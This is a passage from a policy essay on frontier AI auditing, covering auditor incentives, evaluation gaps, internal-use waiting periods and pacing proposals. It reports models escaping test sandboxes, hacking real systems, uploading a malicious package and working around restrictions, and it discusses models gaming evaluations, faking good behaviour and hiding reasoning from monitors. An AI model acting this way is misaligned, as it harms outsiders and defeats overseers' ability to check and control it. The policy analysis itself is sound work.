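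The paper also suggests remedies that would apply regardless of who pays for the audit. Standard contracts would make it harder to shop around for a favourable auditor, and staff would have to wait before moving between auditors and developers. Lead auditors would hold no shares in the companies they audit. Excluding everyone with shares would be risky, because many of the people who understand frontier AI best own some.

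They also propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the accounting scandal at Enron. It could have a second team repeat an audit with the same access, and withdraw the first auditor's accreditation if the work was poor. This seems the most direct way to discourage leniency, because an auditor that misses a fault would risk losing its accreditation. But it needs legislation to have real force, and enough qualified people to check work that only a few organisations can do.

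### When only some developers take part

Voluntary audits can reward or penalise a careful developer. If customers pay enough extra for audited models, the developer recovers its costs and competitors have a reason to follow. If they don't, the developer loses money on the audit and may have to release later or disclose faults that its competitors never looked for. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to bring a competitive advantage, but they acknowledge that if only some companies take part, the responsible ones could be at a disadvantage and the public could be left exposed to the least careful ones.

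If audits succeed, they would create a problem for small firms. In the low-stakes version of the lemons example, a small developer could sell a sound system for 45 without an audit. Once larger competitors can prove that their systems are sound, buyers will become more suspicious of unaudited ones. They may no longer pay even the 40 that the small firm needs to cover its costs. An audit can then become necessary in practice even though the law doesn't require it, and the firms least able to afford one lose customers they already had.

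The paper's first remedy is to increase demand. It recommends audit requirements in government procurement and a quick government decision on whether insurers may exclude AI risks. A business that knows it has no cover has more reason to choose an audited model than one that wrongly assumes it is covered. Procurement rules, however, affect only developers that sell to governments.

If the law required every developer above some threshold to be audited, competitors could not save money by skipping audits. Brundage and colleagues consider such a requirement a hedge in case market pressure proves too weak, but warn that it could burden developers without making AI much safer. Much would depend on the standard that auditors applied. As of January 2026, most of the relevant laws required companies to have a safety policy but set few requirements for its quality, so a developer with a weak policy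 could pass an audit by following it.

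## The case that test methods, not release speed, are the limit

How long developers wait before a release matters less if nobody can tell a safe model from an unsafe one. Suppose a developer plans to release a model in March, and the available tests can't show whether it is safe. Postponing the release to May to run the same tests again would add little safety. Moving it forward to February wouldn't help a hospital that needs evidence of safety before it buys, because that evidence still wouldn't exist. On this view, the main limit is the quality of the tests, and better tests would allow both safer releases and wider use.

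Like the lemons argument, this one applies mainly to buyers with a lot to lose.

### From a "science of evals" to an evaluation gap

*We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024), by Apollo Research, the assessor that focuses on scheming, made an early version of the argument. It compares AI evaluations unfavourably with the tests that manufacturers run on shoes, which they bend repeatedly to see how the material wears, and with the much stricter tests on aircraft. Aviation's pioneers were mainly trying to get planes to fly reliably. Companies and governments began to agree on basic standards from about 1920, and statistical analysis started to back those standards only after about 1960. Apollo calls a field "ready for law" once people agree on how to run a test and on what should follow from each result. A mature test might also support a numerical guarantee, for instance that a bad outcome has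 less than a 1 in 10,000 chance under normal use. The newsletter *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024) applauded the proposal but warned against repeating existing work.

Ten months later, Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) named the problem and argued that policymakers and companies overestimate how many good safety evaluations exist and underestimate how long new ones take to build. Building a single high-quality set can take a small research team months. Apollo expected the gap to widen because more capable models can do more things that need testing, and the tests become more complicated. It based its view that existing tests amount to spot checks on informal conversations with developers, government bodies and other assessors. Apollo would also benefit from the funding it recommends.

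Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use "evaluation gap" for a related but different problem, which is that a model's results in tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in practice. Writing more tests would narrow Apollo's gap but not necessarily this one. Tests often overstate how well a model does real work, but they can also miss dangerous abilities. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* describes an emerging consensus across countries that the gap needs closing promptly. Agreeing on that is not the same as agreeing that developers should improve tests instead of waiting, and Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations.

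By the summer of 2026, people who had built the testing bodies shared this worry. Taylor, who set up CAISI and now runs a company called Axiomatic AI, describes a growing "verification asymmetry" in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), in which AI's abilities improve quickly but the capacity to check them doesn't. That summer, an OpenAI system produced new mathematical results with proofs that others could check independently, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their systems had hacked other companies during testing. Taylor wants public, standardised testing tools that include formal reasoning checks. Such checks suit precise claims, such as that a program never reads outside its own memory. It is much harder to write "won't help a novice make a weapon" in a form that a computer can prove.

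### How much a pass is worth

The value of an audit depends heavily on the share of flawed systems it catches. Suppose, for illustration, that one system in ten has a serious flaw, and that the audit catches 30% of flawed systems and wrongly fails 5% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 systems, it would pass 855 of the 900 sound ones and 70 of the 100 flawed ones. So 70 of the 925 systems that pass, or about 7.6%, would have a serious flaw, compared with 10% before the audit.

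For any detection rate *d*, the chance that a passing system is flawed is 0.1(1 − *d*) ÷ (0.1(1 − *d*) + 0.855).

| Detection rate | Flawed systems that pass | Chance that a passed system is flawed | Systems that fail | Share of failed systems that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 10.0% | 50 | 90% |
| 30% | 70 | 7.6% | 75 | 60% |
| 80% | 20 | 2.3% | 125 | 36% |
| 91% | 9 | 1.0% | 136 | 33% |

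At a detection rate of 5%, the audit fails flawed and sound systems equally often, so passing doesn't change the chance that a system is flawed. To reduce that chance to 1% among systems that pass, the audit needs a detection rate of about 91%. Weak tests also hold back useful products, because at a 30% detection rate most of the systems that fail are sound.

Raising the detection rate from 30% to 80% means that 50 more systems fail, all of them flawed. Fewer systems pass, but a cautious buyer can put much more trust in the 875 that do.

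The 10% is the least certain number here, because nobody knows what share of frontier models have serious flaws. If the true share were 2%, a detection rate of about 53% would be enough to reach 1%, but if it were 30%, the detection rate would have to be about 98%.

### When more time helps

Extra time raises the detection rate if testers use it to try something new, such as a more skilled attack, a larger computing budget or a test whose bugs have been fixed, but asking the same questions again mostly produces the same answers.

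Suppose one set of tests can reveal only 40% of serious flaws, however long testers run it, and a better set can reveal 95%. In both cases, each week of testing finds half of the remaining flaws that the tests are able to reveal. Keeping the other invented numbers the same gives these results:

| Weeks of testing | Weaker tests: detection rate | Weaker tests: chance of a flaw after a pass | Better tests: detection rate | Better tests: chance of a flaw after a pass |
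|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 8.6% | 48% | 5.8% |
| 2 | 30% | 7.6% | 71% | 3.3% |
| 4 | 38% | 6.8% | 89% | 1.3% |
| 8 | 40% | 6.6% | 95% | 0.6% |

One week of the better tests leaves less risk than eight weeks, or even a year, of the weaker ones. In the lemons example, sound systems found buyers only if the audit caught at least 55% of faulty systems. The better tests exceed that level in the second week, and the weaker ones never reach it. In this case, improving the tests allows an earlier release, more safety and more sales.

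But time still matters. The second week helps somewhat even with the weaker tests, and extending the better tests from one week to four cuts the remaining risk by more than three-quarters. Once the weaker tests have found nearly everything they can, test quality is the only limit. A team that has had three days with a model may need both better tests and more time.

More testing can also produce more false alarms. The table assumes the whole audit fails 5% of sound systems. If each weekly round separately failed 5%, about a third of them would fail at least once over eight weeks.

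Apollo ran into this problem when it tested Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. According to gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo didn't expect to learn much without substantial further experiments. Another week of the same tests would probably have been wasted, but a few months to design different ones might have helped.

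Those months don't have to delay a release. Apollo Research estimates that running evaluations is often a small fraction of the total effort and cost, perhaps 10%, and most of the rest can be done before the model exists. A test that takes nine months to develop and three weeks to run then adds at most three weeks to the schedule, provided the test is still adequate for the new model.

### What makes a test good enough for a release decision

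A test has to measure the harm in question, draw out the model's full ability, predict how the model will behave in use, and still distinguish strong models from weaker ones. If it fails at any of these, a passing result can be uninformative.

Measuring the right thing is difficult even when the subject seems concrete. SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 software problems, became a common stand-in for a model's ability to work alone and to speed up AI research. According to Apollo, a significant number of the problems later turned out to be unsolvable or too vague, and skilled engineers had to check them by hand to produce a corrected version. Even the corrected version mostly measures how well a model fixes software, which is only indirect evidence of what it could do if it escaped its developer's control.

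For some harms, no test before release is likely to work. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) gives the examples of emotional dependence on a chatbot and loss of skills, which build up over months of use. It reports that only 9% of AI-based tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for monitoring after release. Better monitoring would do more about these harms than a better pre-deployment audit.

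A test of dangerous abilities also has to measure the model's best performance. In 2024 Apollo Research cited a finding that small changes in prompt formatting could shift some models' accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, and noted that Google's Gemini Ultra beat GPT-4 on a well-known exam with one way of prompting and lost with another. Those models are long out of date, but the difficulty remains. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2026 that raising the cap on an AI agent's computing budget changes both its measured ability and how fast the most advanced models appear to be improving.

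Testers have no agreed way to say how hard they tried, or what a more determined user might get out of the model. *Development and interpretation of evals is complicated*, a reply to Apollo's essay, argues that testers probably can't ever fully solve this by looking only at a model's answers, but that better methods might show that the chance is acceptably low for more kinds of catastrophe. That could be enough to decide whether to release a model.

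Test results also have to hold in real use. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on the format of the test. A hospital that connects a model to its own software therefore can't assume that a multiple-choice test score still holds. Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, can change what the model does, which makes its behavior in real use even harder to predict.

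Finally, a test stops being useful for the strongest models when they all score near the top, which is known as saturation. Anthropic conceded this for Opus 4.6, writing that most of its automated evaluations "no longer provide useful evidence for ruling out" the level of autonomy at which it would require stricter safeguards (quoted in gu-log's *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice*, 2026). *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* reports that an experimental set-up achieved a 427-fold speed-up on one task where the threshold was 100-fold. Anthropic's judgement then rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 people and on qualitative impressions. A saturated test can't show how far beyond the threshold the best models are, though a low score on it can still show that a small, cheap model lacks an ability.

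### Whether rules have to come first

Some supporters of compulsory audits argue that even if test methods are the limit, governments shouldn't wait for better ones before requiring audits. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power didn't have mature safety science when regulation began, they say, and the need to satisfy regulators helped to produce it.

Apollo Research's own account of aviation history gives them some support. It includes the US Air Commerce Act of 1926, passed more than 30 years before Apollo Research says statistical analysis began to back safety standards. Apollo Research also accepts that there is little incentive to build or pay for evaluations while most of the work rests on voluntary commitments. A developer whose current tests allow it to release a model has little commercial reason to fund harder ones. In comments to NIST, the US standards agency, Apollo Research argued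 that clear standards could make investments less risky and help businesses plan how to enter markets.

But a rule that arrives too early can leave people unsure what it requires. The EU's AI Act puts models with "high impact capabilities" in a category with extra duties, and evaluators are meant to identify those capabilities with appropriate tools. Apollo noted that, as of November 2024, nobody had specified what the capabilities were. Bengio and colleagues warn more generally that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. A law that required a good score on a particular benchmark would be especially vulnerable to this, since models could saturate the benchmark before the law took effect.

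A government could require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer would choose the test methods, and would have a reason to invest in better ones if the evidence fell short. If the regulator blocks models that lack a convincing case, the pressure to improve methods is strong, but useful models may stay off the market until the methods improve. If developers can release those models anyway, the rule delays nothing and probably does little to improve testing.

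### Whether money and access are scarcer

Several evaluators interviewed in July 2026 for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* had more practical complaints. Testers often share a single connection to the model, with capped usage, so they can't run large tests in the time available. Computing costs are also rising. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed these problems to developers giving access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* likewise objects that outside testers get only days.

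Sometimes evaluators know what to build but can't afford it. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the other bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, the flaws alone would cost $1–2 million for a benchmark with 20 of them.

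More access and money won't help if the results are uninformative, a concern Brookings raises in *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Better methods can also save money. AISI has released a tool that continues an evaluation where the result is uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough.

The main limit on testing probably depends on the risk. For hacking, evaluators know fairly well what test they want, and money and access seem to limit them more than methods do. When a model might behave well only because it recognises the test, it is less clear what they would spend a larger budget on.

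### Releasing without good evidence

The strict version of the argument is also hard to reconcile with the fact that developers keep releasing models. In 2025, several companies' tests couldn't rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that the companies added safeguards and released the models. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 even though most of its automated tests for autonomy were no longer informative. Apollo predicted in 2024 that developers would probably make high-stakes decisions with whatever evaluations were available.

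Poor test methods therefore limit only developers that choose to wait for evidence or that someone else can force to wait. A developer might have promised not to release a model without certain evidence, or a bank might refuse to buy a model without it. A developer that has made no such promise and sells mainly to consumers can release its model anyway, and competition gives it a reason to. Park (2026), in *No Lab Scores Above C- on Existential Safety*, a machine-written article, calls evaluation infrastructure "the binding constraint on the agent economy", but also observes that companies are already deploying agents.

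Supporters of the argument can reply that they mean only deployment that people have good reason to trust, which excludes some products on sale. Better tests might also restrain an unwilling developer, because it is easier to release a model after an ambiguous result than after it fails a test that most experts accept. Apollo Research expected companies to challenge costly decisions against deployment in court, and thought that the evaluations of 2024 couldn't withstand that scrutiny.

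## The case for checking earlier, and the case for slowing down on purpose

Anthropic's staff began using the first version of Mythos on February 24, 2026, and four months later the company still hadn't released it to the public, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on a blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. An audit just before public release would have started months after employees began using the model. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thinks that is the wrong time to check. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote in a post that Axios quoted in July. A capable but misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend, could do damage while the developer is still training or testing it.

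Other people want audits to cause delay. They think companies are making models more capable faster than anyone can learn to control them. They consider the most useful checks to be those that stop a developer from using its new model to build the next one, which are also the checks that critics of audits worry about most.

### How a model can do harm before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argued for earlier checks because insiders could misuse an unreleased model, the model could act against its developer, and thieves could steal its weights. METR agreed that testing before release can prevent many harms. But it also wanted developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, test for dangerous abilities earlier, and improve security throughout.

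The case for checking earlier has become stronger as AI does more of the research on AI. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* (2026). *Beware delaying public deployment* describes how this could go wrong. A misaligned model does most of the research on its successor, and so shapes the successor's aims. By the time an auditor examines the successor for release, it may be able to fake good behaviour, and competitors may be pushing the company to launch. Nobody has observed this whole sequence, but if the danger is real, the first model should be checked before it starts work on its successor.

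Developers may also protect the public better than they protect themselves. According to Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning warned that companies have often not applied safeguards to the models they use internally.

A check at public release could even make things worse by keeping a model inside the company longer, where only a small group can use it and few outsiders can study it or prepare for it. The essay therefore tentatively recommends against delaying a public release without also slowing development and internal use. Misuse is the hardest case for this advice. The essay concedes that keeping a model from the public probably reduces the risk of misuse in the short term, and that releasing it lets rivals use it to speed up their own research. A few months' delay still seems worthwhile for a model that could help a novice make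 a biological weapon.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face on their own during OpenAI's safety testing. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies also escaped their test environments that summer, and that some hacked real systems while trying to complete a task.

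Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models were told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In its September assessment, Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt at concealment.

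On October 9, Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal use. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and the police complained that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it.

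So a model can harm outsiders before its developer releases it, even during the tests that are supposed to make it safe. The incidents are weaker evidence for the rest of Hobbhahn's argument. In Anthropic's four cases, an auditor could have found the configuration error by inspecting the network, without examining the model. Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since 2025, so the false tip is better evidence of how Anthropic supervised its own use of AI than of how unreleased models behave. None of these cases shows that a model was trying to gain freedom for its own sake, and nobody outside the companies knows how many tests ended without trouble.

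Earlier testing could also cause more incidents, since testers would be running models with fewer safeguards. Lawrence Chan told Axios that better-sealed test environments and closer monitoring would help, but that it is hard for people to contain something much smarter than they are.

The break-ins delayed development. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its newest models intended for release. It later resumed some of this work under stronger controls and left the rest paused, TechRepublic reports. Inspecting the test environment in June might have saved time by preventing the break-in and the pause.

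Since outsiders rely on companies to disclose these incidents, reporting rules may matter as much as audits. METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators in September that policymakers need reliable information about what people have observed AI systems do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). OpenAI argues that the law should require developers to promptly notify anyone whose systems their models break into (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

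### Assessing a company at regular intervals

METR has tried checking companies on a schedule that doesn't depend on their releases. Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, it assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and see the model's raw reasoning traces, and shared private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge or permission.

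METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have made it highly robust against security measures. METR expected that to change substantially within months, and it did more assessments between August and October.

Like Illinois's annual audit, this kind of assessment needn't delay any release, but its results can be out of date. On November 5, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. That disagreement would have been more useful in July, because a developer that finishes a model every 90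 days would have had another one by November.

These assessments also need much deeper access than evaluators get from a few weeks of asking a model test questions. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team roughly the same access as an employee. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions.

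Readers of the first results still have to take a lot on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say where the redactions mattered, but a hospital reading the assessment would not have enough evidence to judge whether those conclusions are right.

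Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, thinks outside investigators should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can check their reasoning and companies can copy one another's safety methods.

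METR is also open about how much it depends on the companies' goodwill. In the February pilot, any company could have dropped out without METR disclosing it. METR contested relatively few redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. The companies had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement, but Anthropic could have vetoed a lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although Anthropic redacted nothing. A legal right of access would make assessors less dependent on the companies, but it wouldn't settle how much the assessors could publish.

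### A fixed wait before internal use

A simpler idea is to make developers wait before they use a new model themselves. Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes that a developer first send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies an exact checkpoint. The developer could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. Lawmakers would start with 10 days and might eventually raise the wait to 90, because some problems, such as those that arise when many agents work together, take longer to appear.

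Suppose the wait is 30 days, and a developer files one checkpoint on March 1 and a better one on March 15. Staff can use the first from March 31 and the second from April 14. The developer can keep training during the wait, so its staff keep getting new models, each about a month late.

The rule would apply only to models substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, and never to models below a minimum level of capability. In an emergency, the auditor could release one checkpoint early, for instance to counter a model that was already causing damage. Wang considered blocking the next round of training as well, but decided against it because developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Better training methods would also accumulate during the wait and could produce a sudden jump in capability afterwards.

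A fixed wait is easy to check, since the auditor mostly needs to know when the developer filed the hash and when staff started using the model. Nobody has to agree on what counts as a pass. But extra time helps little if the tests are poor, so a wait is more reliable for slowing deployment than for finding flaws.

It also slows research, because researchers could have used the model they are waiting for to build the next one faster. Some of the lost work could be safety research. Wang's rule would allow staff to test the new model for safety, but apparently not to use it as an assistant on other safety projects. A narrower rule could allow that, but much of the same work improves both safety and capability, so the auditor would have to decide which projects counted as safety research.

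Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* proposes limiting companies' internal research to publicly released models. This would give a company a strong reason to release its best model quickly, which would appeal more to people worried about secrecy than to people worried about misuse.

### Audits that are meant to cause delay

*Beware delaying public deployment* objects to delaying release alone, but some people would stop the research too. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, starts with tests for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and tells other developers, who also pause related work. They resume once they have taken precautions and met certain safety thresholds. One version is entirely voluntary and relies on public pressure.

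The obvious weakness is that a competitor might not join in, so some supporters of compulsory audits would give a regulator the power to block releases. In one plan, the government sets a safety standard and the developer submits a safety case. Independent auditors check it, and the developer can't release the model until the case is good enough. The rules would initially cover only the ten to twelve largest developers, those spending at least about $10 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would also have to report incidents after release.

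The plan's supporters don't want to stop AI development, though they think the auditors and regulators would be useful if governments ever decided on a wider pause. The check would still come at release, and they leave open whether to extend it to training and internal use. That is a large gap after the break-ins, and it would be odd to stop a company from selling a model while letting thousands of its employees use it.

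OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for slowing development itself in *An Alien Mind*, an essay published on September 6, 2026, and quoted at length by TechRepublic. He wrote that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their reasoning traces. Pachocki thinks these traces are becoming less dependable, because models are getting better at manipulating their reasoning and can do more without putting it into words.

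"I expect and hope for voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace," Pachocki wrote, until companies have shared safety requirements backed by outside auditors, governments or international bodies. The essay didn't announce a slowdown, and Pachocki also gave a reason to keep going: more capable AI could help protect critical infrastructure from AI attacks. Three days later, Lehane wrote that OpenAI should put safety first where it can't meet a safety requirement without slowing the growth of capabilities.

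### Anthropic's delay and what it achieves

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several delays at once:

- Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. Smaller-scale research would continue.
- It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.
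- It had limited its own use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls.
- As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using any model that advances the frontier for research on improving later models.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the six-week delay, and that it could last longer if Anthropic wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic postponed the start of training, though Johnson describes this as delaying a release.

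In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also wants a law covering every frontier developer. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.

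Finally, the law would limit the pace of development, either by capping the computing power companies use for research or by blocking models that lack adequate safeguards. Amodei prefers the second option because it rewards companies for making safer technology. The government could block internal use and training as well as public releases, under a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary decisions.

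The AI Futures Project supports that power but doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment is so poor. It would rather cap computing power. The project also used its own model of AI progress to estimate the effect of Anthropic's delays. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, but thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The calculation assumes that one training run is delayed while the rest of Anthropic's research continues.

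A simpler calculation, with invented numbers, shows how postponing a model by six weeks can set research back by a few days. If the model would have made research 6% faster, six weeks without it would mean losing 42 × 0.06, or about 2.5 days of progress. If it would have made research 50% faster, the loss would be three weeks. Delaying a training run therefore matters more when AI does more of the research, and it matters most if the research stops too.

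Waits that apply to every new model cause more delay. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that a 14-day wait for each of six generations of models would add at most 84 days, and calls Anthropic's offer wholly inadequate. He reaches that figure by assuming that all progress stops during each wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that each wait delays progress by less than its full length, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate the effect of moving computing power from capabilities research to other uses, such as serving customers.

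| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait before internal research use | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait before internal research use | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait before internal research use | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
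| 60-day wait before internal research use | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | Rapid, AI-driven acceleration of progress | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

These figures are rough, and they aren't independent. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, and Larsen and Dean published their estimate on the project's blog. The group wants AI research paused as soon as possible, so it has no reason to make modest measures look sufficient. Still, the ranking makes sense. In his first essay on the subject, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, and only the cap comes close to that.

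### Whether one company should slow down alone

If a company that leads its nearest rival by three months stops for good, the rival catches up three months later and development at the frontier continues. The company has delayed the first dangerous model by at most three months, unless its decision changes what others do or the rival depended on copying its models. If the two companies were already level, the delay could be zero. The same limit applies to an audit that only one company agrees to.

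In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense competitive pressure on companies and countries not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development together.

Amodei opposes a full stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. He hopes rivals will copy Anthropic's safety practices, especially if job candidates tell those rivals that they chose Anthropic because of them. He thinks this works best when Anthropic leads, but admits that leading also speeds up the field. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic could set an example from second place, and that its best practices are still far from good enough to justify the race.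 Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. If the danger is that great, even a delay of 2 to 3 days would be worth having, though it would do little to solve the problem.

A joint slowdown would last longer, but each company would need to know that the others were complying. Pachocki has suggested a common limit based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that the limit would help but that developers could game it. For example, a company could build a very capable model that scored badly on ordinary text because it never used the letter Z.

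Under Larsen and Dean's cap, companies would instead have to disclose how they divide their computing power among research, customers and other uses, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. The auditor wouldn't have to judge whether any model was safe, so the poor state of safety tests would matter much less. Even then, Lifland doubts the United States could slow down for long enough by itself. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably need an agreement between the two countries.

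## How long audits take and whether they have delayed releases

Every position in this debate depends on a guess about how long audits take, and developers publish few of the dates. The best public record is Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Chen gathered the entries with Claude Opus 4.6 and checked only some of them, so a few may be wrong. METR confirms one of the most important entries, that it received GPT-5 four weeks before release. The dates for the latest models come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

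In the table, "access" is how long the assessor could use the model before release, and "work" is how long the testing reportedly took. A dash means there is no published figure.

| Model and release | Assessor | Days of access | Days of work | Days from first access to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | – | – | Under 7 months |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | – | – | About 75 |
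| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | At least 12 | 12 | 15 |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | At least 6 | 6 | 9 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | – | About 7 | – |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | – | 15 to 21 | – |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Up to 28 | About 21 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Under 7 | – | 7 |
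| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | – | About 14 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | – | 8 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | 7 | At least 2–3 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | 7 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | – | – | 12 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | – | 8 | – |
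| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 | 3 | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | – | 18 | 22 |

Nearly all the work in the table was evaluation rather than full auditing, so the table probably understates how long a full audit would take. The figures are also uncertain. OpenAI put METR's work on o3 and o4-mini at 15 days, while METR put it at three weeks. For GPT-4, OpenAI began recruiting experts seven months before launch but did not say how long any of them had access to the model.

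Many models are missing because nobody disclosed how long their audits took. METR, for example, describes its access to GPT-5.6 Sol in some detail, including a version without safeguards and the model's raw reasoning, but doesn't say how long the testing lasted. Developers may be more willing to disclose a long testing period than a short one, or assessors may be more likely to mention a short one when they are unhappy with it.

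### Whether testing windows have shrunk

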